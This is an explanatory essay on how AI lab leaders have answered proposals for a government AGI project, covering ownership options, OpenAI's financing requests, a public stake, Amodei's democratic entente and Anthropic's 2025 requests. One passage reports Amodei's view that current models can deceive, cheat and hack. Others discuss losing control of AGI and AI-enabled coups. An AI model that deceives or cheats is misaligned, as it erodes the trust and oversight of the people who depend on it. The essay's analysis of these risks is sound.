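# What AI lab leaders have said about a government AGI project and about partnership with government

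## What a government AGI project would be, and what the alternatives are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A handful of companies, called frontier labs because they train the most capable models, are trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei (who prefers the term "powerful AI") and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, some American officials and researchers have argued that private firms should not be doing this, or at least not alone. The government could build AGI itself, take over the labs, or leave them in private hands and work with them through contracts and law. Altman and Amodei have both responded, and both could gain or lose a great deal of money and power depending on which option is chosen.

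### The possible arrangements

Regulation leaves companies the most control. They own the models, and the state sets conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how these conditions could tighten. At first a company would only notify the government of a very large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need a regulator's approval before starting. The regulator could also block the release of a model that had done badly in independent tests.

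In a public-private partnership, companies still build and own the AI, while government supplies some mix of land, power, money, intelligence, security help, testing and contracts. Public shareholding goes further, because the state or a public fund buys stock in the companies. A small stake brings little control unless it comes with special rights, such as a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions.

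Soft nationalization means the state gains much of an owner's control through orders, contracts or rules, without taking ownership. The obvious American tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an extreme use of the Act, in which the government claims so much of the country's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) that nobody outside its own project can train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but its feasibility is disputed, especially without Congress or the courts.

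Nationalization in the strict sense means the state takes ownership or full control of a company, as the US government briefly did with General Motors in 2009. A central project combines the leading teams and their compute in one programme under state direction. A government could do either without the other. It could own three labs and let them compete, or direct one project whose staff all work for private firms.

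Because the names for these proposals don't have fixed meanings, it helps to ask four questions about each one: who owns the developer, who pays for compute, who can stop a training run or a release, and who decides on military use. The typical answers are below.

| Arrangement | Who owns the developer? | Who pays for compute? | Who can stop a run or release? | Who decides on military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
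| Regulation | Private investors | Investors and customers | The company, plus a regulator where the law gives it a veto | The company, through what it agrees to sell |
| Public-private partnership | Private investors | Mostly investors, with some state help | The company, within the law and its contracts | Both sides, by negotiation |
| Public shareholding | Private investors and the public | Investors, the state among them | The board, unless the state holds a veto | The company, with some state influence |
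| Soft nationalization | Private investors, on paper | Investors and government orders | In practice, the government | In practice, the government |
| Nationalization | The state | Mostly taxpayers | The government | The government |
| Single central project | The state, or firms under contract to it | Mostly taxpayers | The project's leadership, or a board with legal powers | The government |

Real proposals do not fit neatly into the table's rows. Belfield's paper also proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", which would move frontier training runs into heavily secured joint facilities and, in a late phase, absorb any projects that remained outside. Despite its name, this proposal belongs near the bottom of the table.

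People debating a government AGI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate that each cost roughly 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its guidance and propulsion work had uses well beyond the Moon. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, would model any AGI programme on Apollo.

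The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both relied heavily on private contractors. DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and Grumman built the lunar lander. They were still government programmes, because the government set the goal, paid for the work and decided when to drop the bomb or launch the rocket. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, yet controls them more tightly than most companies. It is their main buyer, issues security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners, places its own staff in their plants and can require them to fill its orders first. An AI lab could therefore stay privately owned and still lose most of its say over how the military uses its technology.

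### Who asked for a project

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI would arrive and what would follow. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre "around 26/27" and that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the project could stop short of literal nationalization. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and government. He conceded in a footnote that even this would be unusually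 private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a forecast rather than a recommendation, though much of the chapter argues that the project is also the only sane choice. He had interests of his own. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April (in his telling, for showing a safety document to outside experts), and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

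The political part of Aschenbrenner's forecast was behind schedule by spring 2026, though his deadline has not yet passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a tally as of 21 May 2026, credits him with most of his technical and infrastructure predictions but finds no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. The government had also not used the Defense Production Act for a government AGI project, although the defense secretary threatened to invoke it in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

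The official call came five months after the essay, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated 19 November. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it, and the commission cannot make policy. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the top priority level for government orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of all others.

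This is much less than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. He added that Apollo and the Manhattan Project were also contracts with industry. The recommendation therefore covers who pays, but not who would own the resulting system or who could halt it. When asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged there were risks and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

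### The arguments for a project

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of espionage is nearly enough to settle the matter. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He writes that it is "probably impossible for a private company to get good enough security" if stealing weights becomes the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Defence would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of the data centres. Some evidence supports him. Belfield, applying a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders but not a capable state.

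The natural reply is that intelligence agencies can protect a company without owning it, as they do with arms makers. I think this reply is right about ownership, but making it means conceding a lot.

 A lab whose researchers need clearances, work under surveillance and cannot freely leave is already some way towards soft nationalization, whoever holds the stock.

Another argument for a government project is legitimacy. Aschenbrenner argues that no private chief executive should have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon in existence, and Altman has remarked that a government project might be better. Bostrom answers that a national project is less representative than it looks. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they all held equal shares in the project and everyone else held none, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal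 shares) to 1 (one person has everything), would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure a company with shares on open sale would spread gains and influence more evenly. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't address Aschenbrenner's concern, because wide shareholding does not determine who gives the orders in a crisis. Bostrom's historical example is more relevant to that concern. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt's death had made him president. Aschenbrenner knows this history too, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

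Supporters also hope that a project would end the commercial race. A lab that takes three months to check a worrying model risks falling behind competitors who won't wait, whereas a merged effort could use some of its lead for safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, says this would require set thresholds at which work stops, a way for technical staff as well as leaders to trigger an emergency pause, and an expert board with binding power from Congress over the training of new models. Without such safeguards, one project could race just as hard as several companies.

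A government project might also just replace a race between companies with a race between states. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risks of a US national project against those of today's light-touch approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means for an international halt, and the ratings are their own judgements. They rate the risk of misuse as high under the light-touch approach and low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to the models. The risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule rise from medium to high. The risk of losing control of the AI is high in both cases.

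### The arguments against

A national project could put extreme power in very few hands, which Bostrom counts among its drawbacks. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of the military, making a coup easier for whoever ran it. He argues that there is "a kind of dual veto" if company and government each hold real power. Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize the country if it wished, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. Nobody proposes to check the state's nuclear weapons by giving companies arsenals of their own. However, he warns in a footnote that a lab's chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. This weakens his answer, because AI could also replace the officers who would refuse illegal orders.

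A state takeover might also slow AI development. Merging the labs would remove the competition between them and some of the variety in their technical approaches, and taxpayers would take on costs that investors now bear. Aschenbrenner expects those costs to reach trillions of dollars, a far larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project took. He also admits that governments start badly: the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 to work on uranium. But the full-scale bomb programme took less than four years from its start in December 1941, and a central project could devote every available chip to one effort. Barnett and Scher, however, would count slower progress as a benefit.

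The objection about foreign rivals comes in part from a lab leader. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, ran the data company Scale AI when he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They imagine a Manhattan Project for AI as a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government has commandeered under the Defense Production Act. The compound would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The three argue that Beijing would sabotage or attack the project rather than let the United States gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. They propose using that threat to build a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no power seeks dominance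 because each expects the others to wreck any attempt.

The desert compound fits Aschenbrenner's forecast better than it fits the Commission's contracts, which could leave the work spread over many companies and sites. A private lab close to a decisive lead would also alarm Beijing. Bostrom accepts that rivals would pursue their own projects in either case, but expects them to try harder against an American state project than against a company in which they could buy shares. To discourage rival projects, Aschenbrenner would offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. Barnett and Scher also see danger in the standoff Wang prefers, rating the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage, just as they do for a national project.

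Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has instead talked of setting up an international equivalent for AI of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. On that model, several governments would own the project, pay for its compute and decide jointly when to stop. Bostrom thinks it could be fairer than an American project and easier for other great powers to accept. But he also thinks secrets would be hard to keep with staff from all over the world, doubts that the project could move as fast as a company, and notes that it would not by itself stop anyone from running a national project alongside it. In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in April, Hassabis told an audience that the world needs more coordination, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

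Hassabis's more recent proposal is much more limited. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would change who can stop a release, but the labs would keep their owners and still pay for their own compute. By August Hassabis had stepped back from the daily running of Google DeepMind and, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), was discussing the plan with the leaders of other labs.

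## OpenAI's case for public investment and private development

Seven weeks after Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the Washington Post (25 July 2024), setting out his own plan for keeping authoritarian governments from leading in AI. He shared many of Aschenbrenner's fears, including that hackers would steal model weights, but he did not ask the government to run AI development. He explained the American lead by saying that "our political system has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*).

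Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes at length four requests from Altman. He wanted government and industry to work together on defences for data centres and model weights. He wanted policymakers to help companies build far more data centres and power plants. He asked Washington to clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips and training data could sit in data centres abroad. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition that set global norms for AI. In return, the country would keep its lead over China, but the government would not get shares in the labs or a say over what they trained.

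Altman suggested two very different models for the global norms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government set up in 1998, coordinates internet addresses. A body like the IAEA could send inspectors to OpenAI, while one like ICANN would mostly keep a shared technical system running. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, responded the same day in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. He agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought they would not be enough unless Congress also acted on safety.

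### What a data centre would return

OpenAI made an economic argument in September 2024. Its paper *Infrastructure is Destiny* compares data centres to the fibre-optic cables that put America ahead in the early internet, and promises "New Deal-sized stakes and scale". The company modelled a single five-gigawatt campus, which would use roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, hold 2 million AI chips, cost $100 billion and earn $40 billion a year.

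To estimate the wider effects, OpenAI used an input-output model, which is built on a table of what each industry buys from every other. The model takes the spending on a project, follows it to suppliers, and then adds what all the workers spend in shops and on rent. OpenAI ran it for twelve states. These are the results for Texas:

| Texas, one 5-gigawatt campus | Construction | Each year of operation |
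|---|---|---|
| Jobs on site | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Jobs at suppliers | 8,378 | 27,933 |
| Jobs from workers' spending | 21,962 | 16,346 |
| Total jobs | 44,340 | 48,279 |
| Labour income | $5.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Addition to GDP | $7.1 billion | $20.4 billion |

Once the campus is running, the model adds about eleven jobs elsewhere for each person who works there. That result depends on the $40 billion of revenue and $28 billion of running costs, both from OpenAI's internal analysis. Input-output models also usually assume that spare workers and materials are available at current prices. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a data centre, the model counts the new job but not the hospital's loss. OpenAI describes its estimates as intentionally low because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. Those omissions lower the totals, but readers can't tell from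 the document whether they outweigh the assumption about spare workers.

More importantly, OpenAI did not estimate the cost of the public support it wanted or the resulting tax revenue, so its figures for what a data centre might add to a state's economy can't show that it would repay a subsidy. Labour income would also be only about a fifth of the annual GDP gain in Texas, and most of the rest would go to the owners of capital.

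OpenAI also warned that $175 billion waiting in global infrastructure funds would go to Chinese-backed projects if American ones did not attract it. That amount is less than the cost of two campuses at $100 billion each.

### The requests to Washington

The requests became much more specific in January 2025. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), which the company calls its Economic Blueprint, takes the car industry as its model. Britain had stunted its early car makers with a law that put a flag bearer in front of every vehicle, while America built roads and set national rules. OpenAI wanted the equivalent for AI:

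- "AI Economic Zones", where local, state and federal authorities would speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors.
- Much more federal spending on power lines and data transmission.
- Government briefings on security threats, and access to classified computing clusters where labs could test their models for dangerous abilities.
- Federal rules in place of state ones. Companies that volunteered to test their models with national security agencies would be exempt from state regulation of the same risks.

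The government would learn early what the models could do, get better AI tools for its agencies and, OpenAI argued, gain a lead over China. OpenAI also proposed requiring AI developers to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute", one of the document's few firm obligations on the industry. The labs would keep control over training and release. They could decline the tests, but they would then lose the exemption from state law.

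On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent a longer version to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting comments for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) bears the name of Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. He counted 781 state AI bills and proposed that the Commerce Department run a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would work with it "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would receive classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override those laws.

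Under a voluntary arrangement, companies may share more with officials because those officials cannot punish them. A federal agency with classified knowledge of biological weapons can also test models for that risk better than a state can. But the exemption would remove state rules before any binding federal rule existed to replace them. A lab could run the government's tests, get an alarming result, and still release the model under the proposal.

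Lehane offered the government closer control in one area, custom models for the security agencies. These would be trained on classified data, with the weights probably stored on the agencies' premises. The government would pay for the chips and decide how to use these models, but OpenAI would keep its commercial ones.

He also wanted Washington to use the Defense Production Act on the labs' suppliers, not on the labs themselves. Makers of gas turbines and transformers would have to fill data centre orders first. The president would be using an emergency power to benefit private developers, who would give up no control in exchange.

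### The dispute over guarantees

Both 2025 documents also contained requests about financing, which drew little public attention until November. On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. Asked what government might do, she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said this would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more.

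A government guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. If a guarantee lowers the interest rate on a company's $10 billion loan from 9 percent to 6 percent, the company saves $300 million a year. It keeps the savings and the profits if its data centres make money, but taxpayers owe the lenders up to $10 billion if they fail. Guaranteeing OpenAI's debt was a worrying prospect because, by Altman's account, the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end 2025 with revenue running at a little over $20 billion a year.

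David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Friar had already posted a correction, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that using the word had made her point unclear.

Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure themselves. A government could create a national reserve of computing power, borrow cheaply to pay for it and decide how to use it, as long as the gains also went to the government. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip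 factories in the United States.

With a guarantee, the public takes the loss if a company fails and gets no share if it succeeds. Taxpayers also risk their money on a public data centre, but they own the building and the chips and can rent them to someone else if OpenAI goes under.

But OpenAI had not drawn that distinction before. In January it had asked for "Federal backstops for high-value AI public works" because private markets might not cover the cost of AI infrastructure. It proposed that the government promise to buy some of the output and provide "credit enhancements", which make loans safer for lenders and can include guarantees. In March Lehane listed "Government offtake and guarantees" (offtake is a commitment to buy) among the financing tools OpenAI supported. He attributed these ideas to the administration and tied the guarantees partly to computing power for the government's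 own use, which is closer to what Altman later described. Still, the documents fit Friar's first remark better than Altman's correction. At the least, OpenAI had asked for public credit to support the industry's construction, even if it never applied for a guarantee on its own data centres.

The company was still asking for other kinds of help. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset" and warned that a growing shortfall threatened America's lead. In a letter the same day, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. A tax credit leaves the government no debt to repay, but it shifts part of the construction cost to taxpayers whether or not the project succeeds.

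### Five percent for the public

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5 percent of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said the aim was for other labs to hand over similar stakes. Altman had reportedly first raised the idea in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

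The shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend ($1,000 each in 2025). Unlike Alaska's diversified fund, a fund of AI shares would depend on one industry for its value. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other companies had indicated they would take part.

Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the gift would be worth

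0.05 × $852 billion ≈ $42.6 billion,

or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would receive a little over $6. Other labs' shares would raise the amount, and so would growth in OpenAI's value.

The stake would be even weaker as a source of control. With ordinary voting shares, the government would have 5 percent of the votes, and the other owners could outvote it on everything. Even a much larger shareholder might not choose OpenAI's directors, because the company's nonprofit foundation appoints the board under the structure adopted in October 2025. To veto training runs or releases, the government would need a special share or a law, and it could pass such a law without owning any of the company.

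A stake in OpenAI might also influence the government's own decisions. When the report appeared, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. If blocking a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

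Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted a very different kind of ownership, in which the public would take half of the AI companies. Altman met him privately in June 2026, just after Sanders announced the plan, the Associated Press reported (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on 18 June. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including builders of data centres and advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50 percent. This would double the number of shares and cut an existing 10 percent stake to 5 percent.

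Sanders wants the fund to have voting power in AI companies as well as a share of their money. Under the Senate text, a seven-member commission would exercise all the fund's voting rights and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and the other shareholders could not sue them for it. The fund could not rescue a failing AI company. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, so a 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person.

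Owning half of a company's shares would not always give the government full control, but it would let the government block most decisions that need a shareholder vote. In the earlier table, the bill would fall between public shareholding and nationalization. It also faces serious legal and practical obstacles. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill under the Constitution. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that its definition of an AI company covers a vast number of businesses.

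Trump liked the general idea. He told reporters in early June that public stakes would be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans partners in the AI revolution. Industry supporters were then discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), so OpenAI's figure was at the top of their range. Trump's administration had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to a speaker in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, it paid for that stake with leftover grant money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. No such money exists for the labs, and a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress.

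Sacks's objection to bailouts in the guarantee dispute applies here too. He could say that Washington would let a lab fail because it had no reason to prefer one over another. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of its rivals would have a reason to favour OpenAI. Equal stakes in every lab would remove that reason, but the government would then profit when the whole industry did well and might hesitate to regulate it.

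No agreement seems to have followed. In late August the Congressional Research Service noted that, as of July, the White House had released no details of any stake. Meanwhile, some AI wealth has started to reach the public through private donations to Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028. Reuters reported in *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026) that, according to a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November, one of Anthropic's founders would make a large gift to the programme. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump Accounts explained* that SpaceX and Elon Musk are to give two shares to every active account. These donations give the government no stake or vote in the companies.

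### Who carries the losses

The common criticism of all these plans is that the public would bear the costs while private companies kept the profits and made the decisions. It is strongest against the guarantees and tax credits, and weaker against the 5 percent stake, because the shares would be free and taxpayers would lose no money if they became worthless. The public could bear some costs even without a deal. The Congressional Research Service notes that investment booms in canals, railways and the internet often ended in crashes, and that society may bear some of the damage if AI follows the same pattern.

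Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, proposed a simpler remedy than public shares: "JUST. TAX. THEM." Congress can set a tax at whatever rate it likes without Altman's consent, whereas a company that gives away shares chooses how much to contribute. But a company can use deductions to reduce its taxable profits, while a shareholder benefits when the company's value rises, even before it makes a profit.

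On profits, OpenAI says a public wealth fund would give every citizen a share of the growth, including people who own no stocks. On decisions, Altman wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", and that week he proposed an American-led international forum to set standards for AI. This would give government a firmer role than the voluntary testing OpenAI offered in 2025. His answer on losses, which he first gave in November 2025, is that a company that fails should be allowed to fail, and that the gains from public infrastructure should go to the public. Of the financing tools Lehane listed in March 2025, only the sovereign wealth fund would normally have given taxpayers a share of those gains.

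## Amodei's coalition of democracies and Anthropic's requests to Washington

Altman's requests to Washington were mostly about data centres and how to pay for them, while Amodei started from concerns about war and dictatorship. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly a hopeful essay about medicine and poverty, but in one section he asks what powerful AI would do to peace and democracy. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get to powerful AI first and then share the benefits. He took the name from a paper that RAND was about to publish.

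### How the entente is supposed to work

Amodei's argument starts from the claim that powerful AI brings military and economic dominance. He defines powerful AI as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, in such numbers that one data centre would hold a "country of geniuses". In 2024 he mostly took the military value of such systems for granted, but he spelled it out in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a government with 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. A country three years behind, he suggested, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

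That comparison may exaggerate how quickly the advantage would arrive. Drones need factories and raw materials, and in a footnote to the 2024 essay Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit what AI can do. But the argument holds even if three years aren't worth several centuries, as long as the leader gains an edge that other countries can't ignore.

Amodei also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracies on its own, because better AI improves propaganda and surveillance, an autocrat's main tools. He concludes that democracies must be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people.

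To get that lead, the coalition would secure its chip supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The lead could be temporary. While it lasted, the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than continuing it.

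This last step is the weakest. Amodei calls the whole strategy his "current guess" and says only that democracies "may be able to" make their lead last. A rival might attack before the lead became decisive, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about an American AGI project. China would also have to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits after China had given up the power to demand them.

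The actors in Amodei's plan are all states. He says of companies only that success would require "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments". The coalition could hold its lead with private labs, nationalized labs or a single central project, so someone who supports it could also agree with Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project. But the plan needs the military to have the models, and Amodei did not say what should happen if a lab refused to supply them.

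### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety researcher at MIT, replied within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He calls the entente a "suicide race", which everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish line, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects an American push for AGI to make a Chinese one nearly certain, and he expects both sides to cut corners on safety. He also expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, because most safety training at the time taught models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals.

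Suppose China will build AGI whatever America does, and the two countries would be equally likely to lose control of it. Then America does better by being first, because a democracy would control AGI if anyone did. So a high chance of losing control isn't enough to refute the case for the entente. Tegmark's objection also requires either that racing makes losing control more likely or that China would hold back if America did, and he argues for both.

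Tegmark would instead develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular goals, at full speed and hold back AGI until its makers can prove it safe. Regulators already set numerical safety standards for other technologies. By Tegmark's figures, a jet engine's failure rate must be below 0.0001 percent an hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards for AI out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and could then press other countries to follow. But while governments all learn the same lesson from a plane crash, they may disagree about whether an AGI is controllable until it is too late, and a government that trusted its own lab would have little reason to wait.

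Amodei gave his best answer two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, since Tegmark denies that safe AGI is possible. The promise to stop is also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic would decide when the condition was met and its rivals could carry on.

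On speed, though, Amodei has moved much closer to his critic. In 2024 he wanted democracies to scale quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still wants democracies to stay ahead. He thinks the United States should talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls, and that it could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

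### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

Anthropic turned parts of the entente into requests on 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI sent its own submission to OSTP. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and asked for the following:

| Request | What the state would do | What the company would keep |
|---|---|---|
| National security testing | Preserve the AI Safety Institute, develop tests for dangerous abilities, and hire experts to run them on classified computers | The decision to submit a model, and the decision to release it |
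| Export controls | Restrict more chips, fund enforcement, and make countries with large data centres sign agreements against smuggling | Everything except the freedom to export certain model weights |
| Lab security | Write standards for protecting data centres and weights, and favour secure suppliers when buying AI | The running of its own security |
| Classified channels | Exchange intelligence on threats with the labs, and speed up clearances for their staff | Its choice of research, though the state would decide who got a clearance |
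| Electricity | Aim for 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027, with faster permits, federal land and possibly existing federal funds | Its data centres, and the choice of what to train in them |
| Government use of AI | Find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it | Its right to negotiate terms as a supplier |
| Economic monitoring | Add questions about AI to Census Bureau surveys, and study how AI could change the tax base | Its freedom from any new duty |

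Of Anthropic's requests, the export controls follow the entente most closely. Anthropic wanted Washington to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which matters for newer training methods in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Anthropic also objected that buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. These orders did not count towards a country's chip import limit, so a smuggler might split one large purchase into many small ones.

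Anthropic was more cautious about mandatory testing than it later became. It wrote that labs should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. Until then, a lab could decline a test, or fail one and release the model anyway.

Anthropic's electricity target of 50 gigawatts would power ten of the campuses that OpenAI modelled in 2024. Ten campuses would cost about $1 trillion at OpenAI's price of $100 billion each. Anthropic did not ask for loan guarantees. It expected that training a single frontier model would take five gigawatts by 2027, and warned that without enough power, American labs might move abroad, where foreign governments could steal or interfere with their models.

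Several of these requests would have helped Anthropic's business, because it sells AI to government agencies, it needs electricity, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Required testing and stricter security would have cost it money.

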